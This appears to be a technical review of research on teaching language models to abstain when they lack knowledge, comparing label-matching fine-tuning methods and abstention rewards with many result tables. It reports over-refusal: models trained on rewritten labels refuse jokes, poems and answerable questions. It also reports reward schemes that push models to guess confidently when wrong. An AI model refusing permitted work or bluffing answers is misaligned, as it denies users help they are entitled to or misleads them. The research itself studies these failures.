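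Five open-weight models had an average index of 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 wrong if it had to answer them all. Under the statistical model that Pan and colleagues use, an index of 0.48 implies that it could have answered about 17 of the refused questions correctly. That number would be 25 if the model refused at random, and zero if it refused only the questions it would get wrong.

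Prompts that urged caution made models refuse more often but barely changed how well they chose what to refuse. Across the 16 models tested, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index. The developer mattered more, and Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that a model can become more accurate without getting much better at recognising its own errors.

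### Is "known" a yes-or-no property?

Labelling methods usually treat each fact as either known or unknown, because the developer has to decide whether to keep it. Becker and colleagues concede that this is a simplification, because a model may partially know a fact or recall it only when the question is phrased a certain way. The PaLM results support a graded view, since the harm from rarely recalled facts was between the harm from well-known facts and the harm from unknown ones.

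*Inside-Out* reports both a graded score and a strict one, which counts a fact as known only if every correct answer outranks every wrong one. It uses the graded score as its main measure, partly because a single grading mistake can reverse the strict result. It leaves open whether knowing a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, requires knowing related ones, such as that Paris is in France.

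Even with a graded score, we still have to decide what to measure. Gemma almost never produces "Volvo Buses", but it readily accepts the answer when asked, and its activations distinguish it from the alternatives. Averaging these results would hide the differences between them. Calderon and colleagues avoid this by recording separately whether a model has stored a fact, can recall it directly, and can recall it with reasoning. For labelling, the most relevant of these is whether the model can produce the answer in the mode people will use, with or without reasoning.

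The developer must still choose a cut-off, which depends on how harmful errors are as well as on the model. A fact that the model recalls half the time would fall below the 60 percent break-even point in one of Kang and colleagues' reward schemes, but a smaller penalty for wrong answers could lower that point below 50 percent.

Labels could avoid the cut-off by stating a level of confidence, as in "probably *Solo*", but this requires more precise measurement. For a fact that the model recalls half the time, sixteen samples give a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes nearly 100 samples.

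## Methods that match labels to the model, and what they cost

The mildest way to match a label to a model's knowledge is to keep the correct answer and add a statement of confidence. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first had the model answer every training question once. Each label then contained the true answer, a question asking whether the model was sure, and a reply, which was "I am sure" if the model's own answer had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

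Average precision is high when the answers a model is most confident about are the correct ones. On exam subjects outside the training set, a 13-billion-parameter model's average precision was 77.4 after this training and 67.4 after ordinary SFT. Smaller models gained less, and some did slightly worse. A variant that asked each question ten times and labelled the half with the least consistent answers "unsure" generally did better still.

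These labels still train the model towards answers it doesn't have. The added words help only if someone acts on them, for example by hiding answers the model marks as uncertain.

### Replacing the answer with an abstention

Yang and colleagues went further and replaced the answer. They sampled ten answers from Llama 2 Chat 13B, which had already been fine-tuned, for each of 8,000 trivia questions. If at least one was right, they used one of the model's own correct answers as the label, and otherwise they used an apology for being unable to answer.

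They measured the result with two scores. Prudence covers the questions that the model failed to answer correctly both before and after training, and is the share on which it now abstains. Over-conservativeness covers the questions that it used to answer correctly, and is again the share on which it now abstains. An overall honesty score combines them:

$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{prudence} + 1 - \text{over-conservativeness}\right)$$

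A model that always abstains scores 50 percent, and so does one that never abstains.

The first three columns of results below come from trivia questions. "Unknowable" questions are about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model couldn't have seen, and "familiar" questions are ones it answered correctly before training. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Correct | Abstains on unknowable | Correct on familiar |
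|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 73.7 | 0 | 100 |
| None, but the prompt invites abstention | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 28.9 | 96.8 |
| True answers to unknown questions | 0 | 0 | 71.5 | 0 | 87.7 |
| Abstentions on unknown questions | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 | 34.2 | 95.9 |
| The same, with confidence stated in words on known questions | 58.9 | 10.7 | 73.3 | 79.9 | 96.8 |
| One example per sampled answer, with abstentions in place of wrong ones | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 | 86.2 | 96.2 |

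The third and fourth rows differ only in the labels for questions the model couldn't answer. Training the model on true answers to those questions lowered its score on familiar questions by 12 points, compared with 4 points for abstentions. This is further evidence of forgetting, although the true answers were also terser than the model's own.

The model learned more from labels that reflected how often it was right than from labels based on a single cut-off. With the cut-off alone, it abstained on only a third of the unknowable questions. The last method had the highest honesty score, but on questions from a different source, the model trained with it abstained on 24 percent of those it used to get right.

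### Letting the model write its own labels

An abstention is a poor label when the model could have given most of a long answer. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead had the base model write the label, on the assumption that the model would mostly draw on what it knew.

The first experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies, using two sets of labels for 500 people. The base model wrote one set from memory and the other with retrieved documents, which raised the share of correct claims in its biographies of the test subjects from 39 to 55 percent. The model trained on the retrieval-based labels was nevertheless less accurate than the one trained on labels written from memory. It averaged about two more wrong claims per biography (23.7 against 21.8) and almost the same number of correct ones (13.5 against 13.4).

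The effect was much larger in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. When the preferred biographies came from retrieval and the rejected ones from memory, 23.5 percent of the model's claims were correct. When both came from memory and a fact-checker chose between them, the figure was 41.6 percent.

For general instructions, Lin and colleagues replaced only the labels for prompts that called for facts. For example, they used the base model's answers to a request for a history of coffee but kept the human answer to a request for a story about a pig on the moon. With Llama 2 70B, this lowered the number of wrong claims per biography from 26.8 to 19.5 and the number of correct ones from 21.1 to 19.9. The model was judged about as good on general instructions as one trained on human answers alone. Accuracy rose by 3 points on one of two other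 sets of factual prompts and didn't improve on the other.

Becker and colleagues found no gain from the same approach with Qwen3-4B-Base, probably because a much smaller model writes more false claims into its own labels. Their Evidence Rewrite version checks the claims against Wikipedia. It first asks the model for a longer draft, so that more remains after the check.

### Removing the claims a model is unsure of

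A developer can also start from the human answer and remove what the model doesn't know. UNIT-cut, from *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025), splits the answer into claims and drops those the model assigns a low probability in context.

The same paper proposes a gentler version, UNIT, which keeps the whole answer and has the model state its uncertainty afterwards. This made no significant difference to how helpful or truthful the responses were compared with ordinary SFT, which is unsurprising because the doubtful claims stay in the label.

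Recall Rewrite, the main method of Becker and colleagues, replaces the probability with a test of recall. One prompt in their data asks what dark matter is. The human answer describes it as a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field and may account for about 85 percent of the matter in the universe.

First, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits this answer into claims and sets aside any that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions, leaving eight. It then writes five questions about each claim, such as what percentage of matter is dark. The base model answers every question twice, and GPT-5 mini decides whether each response supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.

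A claim passes the recall rule if responses to at least two questions support it and responses to at most two contradict it. All ten responses about the percentage gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's matter and energy combined, so the claim fails on both counts. Each of the other seven claims had at least eight supporting responses out of ten. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the answer, removing only the percentage.

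The removed claim was true, like many that the method removes. In another case, the human answer correctly traced a lyric to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but the base model always named a U2 song. Filtering left nothing useful, so the label became a refusal.

Across 3,467 answers, the method removed 8,199 of 39,853 claims that needed knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. Some removals were mistakes. For example, the method removed the claim that Warsaw became the Polish-Lithuanian capital in 1596. Nine of ten responses gave the right year, but the questions also asked for the city, and three of those questions got answers with the wrong city. About a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting response.

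### Separating refusals from accuracy

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on 500 requests for biographies. The factuality score is the average share of supported claims per response, with refusals counted as fully supported.

| Labels | Refusals | Supported claims | Claims supported (%) | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 | 33.4 |
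| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 | 76.4 |

The rise from 34.1 to 76.4 greatly overstates the gain in accuracy. Refusals contribute 50.4 points of the final score, because the model refused 252 of 500 requests and got full marks for each refusal.

The rise in the share of supported claims, from 36.0 to 56.2 percent, is a fairer measure, but it also depends partly on refusals. The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused to write about the more obscure people, which left it with easier subjects. For the 248 people both models wrote about, about 48 percent of claims were supported with human labels and 56 percent with Recall Rewrite. By this calculation, about 12 of the 20 points came from the difference in subjects and 8 from more accurate writing.

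The published averages also make it possible to estimate how many claims each change removed.

| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on human answers | 5,060 | 9,000 |
| Removed by refusing more people | 1,410 | 5,130 |
| Removed by changes to the other biographies | 1,090 | 1,890 |
| Model trained by Recall Rewrite | 2,560 | 1,980 |

Refusals avoided more than three false claims for every true one lost, while the changes to the remaining biographies avoided fewer than two. The refusals were mostly well chosen. The model refused to write about 248 people whom the other model did write about. For 224 of them, more than 60 percent of the other model's claims were wrong or unverifiable, and it was mostly right about only one, President Lula of Brazil.

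UNIT-cut looks better by this count. It avoided nearly 2,900 false claims while losing about 20 true ones. Recall Rewrite's accuracy advantage also depends heavily on its refusal labels. When Becker and colleagues kept 100 of these labels instead of 302, the model refused 66 biographies, and 43.9 percent of its claims were supported, slightly below UNIT-cut's 45.1 percent. It also made about 2,000 fewer supported claims than UNIT-cut. A stricter recall rule raised its accuracy to 49.8 percent, and the model refused 65 biographies.

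The differences were smaller on 500 prompts about more varied subjects, such as computing, finance and geography. With human labels, 76.6 percent of claims were supported, compared with 81.2 percent for UNIT-cut and 84.2 percent for Recall Rewrite. The Recall Rewrite model refused 55 prompts, including 8 that the model trained on human answers got mostly right. On one of these 8, about the blood thinner Lovenox, all 21 of that model's claims were correct.

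### Changing only the share of known claims

Recall Rewrite changes the facts in the labels, their length, and the number of refusals. To isolate the effect of the facts, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in which claims that needed knowledge stayed in the answers.

| Known claims in the labels | Refused biographies | Supported claims | Supported, biographies (%) | Supported, varied subjects (%) |
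|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 | 84.7 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 | 78.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 | 79.0 |

Labels made up entirely of known claims gave the best accuracy, but labels with 50 percent known claims scored about the same as labels with none. If each unknown claim did a similar amount of harm, the 50 percent setting should have scored between the other two.

The refusals suggest a reason. All three sets contained the same number of refusal labels, but only the first taught the model to refuse many biographies. The other two also trained the model on hundreds of confident answers full of claims it didn't know, so its lack of knowledge didn't reliably predict a refusal label. Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly placed abstentions failed to teach selective abstention for much the same reason.

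The share of known facts in the labels can't fully explain the model's accuracy. Training on ordinary human labels, in which about four-fifths of the knowledge claims were known to the model, led to lower accuracy on biographies than training on labels with no known claims (36.0 against 39.1 percent). This comparison isn't controlled, because the human labels were longer and had no refusals added by the rewriter. The number of claims also varied within the controlled test, from an average of 16.5 per answer in the first set to 12.6 in the last. The experiment used only one base model.

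### OLMo 3, Llama 3 and developers' own training

The OLMo 3 project publishes its model after each training stage, including SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Becker and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter versions from this full developer training process with their own, trained from the same base.

| Model | Refused biographies | Supported claims | Supported, biographies (%) | Supported, varied subjects (%) |
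|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7 | 77.9 |
| Official, after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7 | 76.6 |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8 | 78.5 |
| SFT on human answers | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3 | 77.9 |
| SFT with Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3 | 82.7 |

Recall Rewrite also improved accuracy on this base model, and it beat every official version on varied subjects. On biographies, the final official model was more accurate and more informative than Recall Rewrite. It refused to write about nearly twice as many people but made about 1,100 more supported claims. Its training data was different, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the later training stages. No one tested whether the benefits of those stages add to the benefits of matched labels.

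*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a form of label matching that Meta used. The developers took passages from the pretraining text, had the model write a factual question about each, and sampled its answers. The model then graded those answers against the passage. The developers trained it to refuse questions where its answers were consistently informative but wrong. This method adds new examples but doesn't correct existing human answers, so the rest of the fine-tuning data can still contain claims outside the model's knowledge.

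### Why matched labels cause over-refusal

Recall Rewrite's mistaken refusals began in its training data. The rewriting model refused seven prompts even though it had removed no claims, including a small logic puzzle about pizza. In 114 of the 302 refusals, it had removed no more than a quarter of the claims that needed knowledge. More than half of those 114 answers contained code, which usually still worked.

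The fine-tuned model learned this behaviour. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing such as jokes and poems. These refusals account for the whole drop in its score, from 57.5 to 54.3 percent. As Becker and colleagues suggest, an easy correction would be to never allow a refusal when no claim has been removed.

The model also refused more questions with false premises or invented concepts, as intended. On one set built by inserting invented concepts into real questions, it refused 79 percent of the altered questions, up from 51 percent with human labels. But the published precision implies it also refused about 47 percent of the unaltered ones, up from 24 percent. Some of those refusals were probably right, since a 4-billion-parameter model may well not know many of the answers.

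Even accurate labels can produce over-refusal. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, identify two causes. First, questions that the model represents almost identically can receive opposite labels because it happened to answer one correctly but not the other, making it harder for the model to learn when to abstain. Second, training changes what the model can answer, so an "I don't know" label that was accurate at the start may be wrong by the end.

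To measure the second effect, they briefly trained a model on questions it already answered well. Its chance of choosing the right option rose on 69 percent of the multiple-choice questions where that chance had been below one half. On open trivia questions, the share was only 12 to 23 percent, so outdated labels may matter much less there.

The method, CRaFT, drops the unknown questions on which the model improved during this trial run. It then keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the remaining unknown questions with the least consistent answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct as percentages of all questions. Abstentions make up most of the remainder.

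| Training | Trivia, right | Trivia, wrong | Search questions, right | Search questions, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 33.2 | 40.3 | 59.7 |
| True answers throughout | 55.0 | 38.1 | 21.0 | 48.5 |
| Abstentions wherever the model was wrong | 45.4 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 25.6 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 19.0 | 27.5 |

Although CRaFT was meant to reduce over-refusal, it gave slightly fewer correct trivia answers than simple relabelling. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, correct answers fell from 63.9 to 53.3 percent. What improved was the balance between right and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues measure this with a score that, for right and wrong shares $c$ and $w$ after training and $c_0$ and $w_0$ before, works out as

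$$c - \frac{c_0}{w_0}\, w$$

For trivia, $c_0/w_0$ is about 2, so one wrong answer cancels two correct ones. CRaFT then scores 21.5, and simple relabelling scores 18.8. If a wrong answer cancelled only one correct answer, the untrained model would score slightly higher than both.

The search questions came from a source that wasn't in the training data. On these questions, 41 percent of the answers the CRaFT model gave were right, compared with 40 percent before training. It would have done about as well by skipping questions at random. Llama 2 7B improved more, from 29 to 41 percent, so the skill of choosing which questions to skip does sometimes carry over to a new source. Both models trained on four abstentions for every answer, which must have encouraged them to abstain.

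Retrieval can make over-refusal worse. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models irrelevant documents, and the models refused questions they could have answered from memory. R-Tuning increased this over-refusal. It fell when the training prompts included both relevant and irrelevant documents and the label was a refusal only when neither the model nor the documents had the answer. For a model that uses retrieval, the relevant knowledge boundary therefore includes the documents it can consult.

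Training for other kinds of refusal may interact with these labels. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations when it refused for lack of knowledge and when it refused for safety. Relative to similar questions that the model answered, both kinds of refusal shifted its activations in much the same direction, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. Teaching safety refusals before CRaFT's abstentions substantially reduced general ability, while the reverse order preserved it.

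Dropping unknown examples to avoid over-refusal, instead of relabelling them, is a weak way to teach abstention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 2.5 percent of a fine-tuning set by its estimated influence on abstention. Rewriting those responses as abstentions consistently made four models abstain more on unanswerable questions, while deleting examples or giving them extra weight had small, erratic effects. However, the paper's main measure counts only unanswerable questions, so it can't show how many answerable ones the models also began to refuse.

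### Changing the loss instead of the text

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, leave the labels as they are and weaken what the model learns from doubtful claims. They rate how well supported each sentence in a label is, and raise a sentence's risk if it depends on a risky earlier one. For a factual token to which the model gives probability $p$, they add a penalty proportional to

$$-\log(1-p)$$

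The penalty grows as the model becomes more confident, so it works against the ordinary loss, which always rewards a higher $p$. The penalty applies only if the label's token is already the model's first choice and would remain so after some of its probability moved to other tokens. As a side effect, PRISM never penalises tokens with the maximum risk rating, because the calculation would move all their probability elsewhere.

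PRISM raised average scores on three factual tests by 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B compared with ordinary SFT. NOVA, which filters out unfamiliar examples, came within a point of PRISM on both Qwen models. SEAL, which gives the model a special token for rejecting a label, came that close only on Qwen3-8B, and on Qwen3-4B it scored about a point below ordinary SFT. On Llama, SEAL made almost no difference and NOVA lowered the average by 4 points. Leaving doubtful claims out of the loss didn't help on Qwen3-4B, the only model for which Xu and colleagues report that comparison in detail. Penalties above the chosen strength lowered that model's general abilities.

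These results provide little evidence about a model's own knowledge boundary. The risk ratings measure how well supported a claim is, not whether it falls within the base model's knowledge. The factual tests also supplied the model with reference text or retrieved documents, so they mainly measured how well it used that material.

### Relabelling for the next base model

A developer who moves to a new base model has to repeat some of this work, and how much depends on the method.

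| Method | Work to repeat for each base model |
|---|---|
| R-Tuning | One answer per question |
| Yang and colleagues | Ten answers per question |
| FLAME | Ten full responses per factual prompt |
| UNIT-cut | A probability for every claim, then new filtered labels |
| CRaFT | Ten answers per open question, a trial training run, then ten more answers |
| Recall Rewrite | Ten short responses per claim, each checked, then new labels |
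| PRISM | Only the training itself |

Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees, or about 1.3 cents per example, plus the computing for the base model to produce nearly 400,000 short responses. At the same rate, the fees for a million examples would be about $12,700. Becker and colleagues consider the procedure too expensive for very large datasets and more useful for diagnosis. Answers that combine many facts or rely on long chains of reasoning are also harder to turn into good questions.

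Matching the data to a second base model should cost less than matching it to the first. Splitting the answers into claims and writing the questions accounted for $29.62 of the total, and neither step depends on the model being tested. Only the checking and rewriting, which cost $14.36, must be redone, at about $4,100 for a million examples. To avoid repeating the first two steps, the developer has to keep the claims and questions as well as the original answers.

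## Can scoring a model's answers replace labelling them?

Reinforcement learning seems to remove the need to test what the base model knows and write labels to match, because the developer scores the model's own answers against the truth instead. If the penalty for wrong answers is large enough, the model should learn to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, and the training can adjust as the model's knowledge changes. Schulman and Goldberg both preferred this approach to SFT.

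### A score that makes abstaining worthwhile

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a simple scoring rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering beats abstaining only above the threshold. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. A model with an 80 percent chance of being right expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points and should answer. With a 60 percent chance it expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ and should abstain. (The paper misprints this penalty as 2. The later version in *Nature*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes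 hallucinations*, has the right figure.)

With no penalty, $t$ is 0 and the expected score is $p$, so any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it guesses on all of them, it will score about 10 points and give about 90 false answers. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the same guesses would score about −260.

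The 2025 paper examined ten popular benchmarks, nine of which graded answers only as right or wrong. Developers choose between models partly on such scores, so they may end up favouring models that guess.

The rule was meant for tests, but it works for training rewards too. If a right answer scores $R$, a wrong one $W$ and an abstention $A$, the break-even probability is

$$\frac{A - W}{R - W}$$

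Scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers therefore give the same break-even point as 1, 0 and −3.

### Rewards on factual questions

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Its training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An abstention scores above the average when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, and below it when the reverse is true. Each group in effect tests what the model knows, and training repeats the test as the model changes.

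The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B answering new questions from memory. The questions come from the same benchmark as its training data. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| SFT on true answers | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" on unknown questions | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Reward that scores abstentions as wrong | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
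| TruthRL | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

Compared with no training, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by about 28 per 100 questions and right answers by between one and two. On Natural Questions, which wasn't in the training data, wrong answers also fell, from 49.2 to 30.9 percent, while right answers stayed at about 44 percent.

The comparison is less fair to SFT than it looks. The abstention labels covered only questions on which all 256 sampled answers were wrong, so a question the model got right 1 percent of the time would usually have kept its correct answer as the label, whereas the reward favoured abstaining whenever the chance of being right was below 50 percent. Training on bare answers may also have discouraged the SFT models from reasoning first. On grade-school mathematics, ordinary SFT cut correct answers from 83 to 16 percent, and the model trained with abstention labels abstained on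 91 percent of the problems.

Another experiment better supports the idea that nobody needs to know the boundary in advance. Wei and colleagues added their knowledge test to the reward, giving a full point for abstaining on questions that the base model had always missed. This slightly lowered the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, from 25.6 to 23.2 points, averaged over four question sets with retrieved documents in the prompt. They suggest that the test was out of date because it measured what the model knew before training.

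They also varied the score for abstaining, again with retrieved documents.

| Score for abstaining | Break-even point | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model abstained more as the break-even point rose, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues prefer a score of 0, which gives the largest difference between the number of right and wrong answers. But in that measure, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If a wrong answer cancels three right ones, a score of 0.5 is best.

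*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) bases its reward on agreement between answers. The model answers each question ten times, adding "sure" or "unsure" each time, with "unsure" treated as an abstention. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing. "Sure" earns a point if at least five of the ten answers agree with the answer it accompanies, and "unsure" earns a point if fewer do.

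This part of the reward doesn't require anyone to know the truth, but it fails without a separate reward for correct answers. In an experiment without that separate reward, the model learned to give low-confidence wrong answers and mark them "unsure", and it abstained on almost everything.

When trained with both rewards, Llama 3 8B handled new kinds of question better than a model trained with R-Tuning, which uses labels. Its accuracy on trivia was 61.7 percent, compared with 68.4 percent before training and 26.3 percent for R-Tuning. But its accuracy on questions from a search engine fell from 37.1 to 21.7 percent. On the kind of question used in training, R-Tuning balanced answering and abstaining slightly better.

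### Questions that have no answer

Some rewards are meant instead to teach a model to abstain when a question can't be answered, for example because a mathematics problem never defines one of its variables. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 examples written by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of questions, about 30 percent of them unanswerable.

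On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, or 1 point if the model also correctly explained what was missing. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" lost 1. (Correct formatting earned a further point on both kinds of question.)

| Training | Abstains on unanswerable (%) | Abstains on answerable (%) | Right on answerable (%) |
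|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| SFT only | 51.9 | 17.3 | 55.4 |
| SFT, then rewards (Abstain-R1) | 68.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |
| No penalty for abstaining on answerable questions | 82.4 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4 | 0.5 | 67.5 |

Over-refusal rose by less than 2 points with the full method but nearly doubled without the penalty for needless abstention. Leaving unanswerable questions out of training raised accuracy on answerable ones by about 10 points (last row).

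This reward doesn't teach a model to recognise gaps in its own knowledge. When a question has an answer, even a wrong guess scores higher than abstaining, so a model that can tell the question is answerable always does better by guessing. A model with no knowledge of the Han Solo film, for example, would lose a point for abstaining on a question about it. High abstention rates on unanswerable questions are therefore weak evidence that a model can tell when to abstain on ordinary factual ones.

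### How rewards for right answers erode abstention

Developers commonly train reasoning models on problems with checkable solutions and give a reward only when the final answer is right. This makes the break-even point zero. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models this way on competition mathematics, and all four became much less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30 percent to 8 percent.

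They then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. With this training, the same model abstained on 85 percent of the word problems. On factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, it abstained on 99 percent, up from 9 percent with the ordinary reward. Its accuracy was 85 percent instead of 90 on grade-school mathematics, and 50 percent instead of 57 on a small set of competition problems. Shi and colleagues didn't test answerable factual questions, so they can't show how much of the 99 percent reflects a general tendency to abstain on factual questions.

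The loss of abstention isn't limited to their experiments. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions with problems such as unknown answers, false premises and missing details. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have an internal signal that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't reflect it. If that is right, the reward has suppressed abstention without removing the signal, which would help explain why so few unanswerable examples can bring abstention back.

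Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. The official OLMo 3 model refused slightly more biographies after it than before.

Newer models abstain more readily but still guess too much. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes many fewer errors than the earlier o4-mini because it often abstains, though it also answers slightly fewer questions correctly. Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on these questions, with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds, but at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent all four scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining every time.

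A simple remedy raised their scores at every threshold. Each model answered twice and then checked whether the two answers agreed, abstaining if they didn't. (With no penalty, it picked the better answer instead.)

Figures for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, support the same conclusion. According to the website Live in the Future, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model had the highest accuracy yet on a test of factual knowledge, at 57 percent, but gave a wrong answer nearly nine times in ten when a question went beyond what it knew. Neither set of results covers the models released since.

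### The first "I don't know"

A reward can reinforce only what a model already says. If each response has probability $q$ of being an abstention, the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^G$$

With eight responses per question, a model that abstains 10 percent of the time produces at least one abstention to reinforce in 57 percent of groups. If it abstains once in a thousand responses, the figure is 0.8 percent.

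The usual solution is to begin with SFT on some labelled abstentions, as Kang and colleagues did. These labels don't have to match the model's knowledge boundary closely, because the rewards can correct errors later.

A model that already abstains sometimes may not need the labels. When Liang and colleagues skipped SFT, their model still learned to abstain on 65 percent of unanswerable questions, only 3 points below the full method. But it abstained and correctly explained the problem on only 8.5 percent of unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1 percent for the full method.

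Developers can also prompt a model to abstain. Shi and colleagues told the model in every question to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. This worked for three of their models, but the fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, hardly abstained on unanswerable mathematics until unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of the training data.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can come to depend too much on an instruction. Training gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so abstaining raised the expected score only when the chance of being right was below 10 percent. After this training, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on trivia fell from 65.9 to 18.8 percent, and its right answers rose from 33.7 to 41.2 percent. Wrong answers fell early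 in training, well before most of the rise in right answers.

To see whether abstention depended on the instruction, they trained a model with the instruction in only half of the prompts, then tested it without the instruction. It no longer abstained on any unanswerable question, probably because it had rarely abstained during training when the instruction was missing, so the reward had few abstentions to reinforce in those prompts.

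Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. With SFT, a developer can instead attach an "I don't know" label to any prompt, with or without an instruction. None of these studies tested whether a mixture of such labels would have prevented the collapse.

### One penalty for every use

A fixed penalty makes errors count equally in every setting, but an assistant that helps someone practise for a quiz should guess more freely than one that answers questions about drug doses. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a single model can adjust how readily it guesses.

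Training a model to do this has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt failed to make the model behave differently at different thresholds, and presents a method meant to do so.

Another option is to have the model state its confidence and let the user or the application decide whether to rely on the answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a suitable reward by averaging the scoring rule over all thresholds. Take the version that gives 1 for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Let $c$ be the model's stated confidence, and let $v$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer counts whenever $c$ is at least $t$, and every threshold is equally likely, the average score is

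$$\int_0^c v\,dt + \int_c^1 t\,dt = cv + \frac{1-c^2}{2}$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is $cp + (1-c^2)/2$. This is highest when $c = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, the reward is the same as

$$v - (c - v)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence then scores −0.81, and one given with 30 percent confidence scores −0.09. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that a developer can weight some thresholds more heavily than others without giving the model a reason to misstate its confidence.

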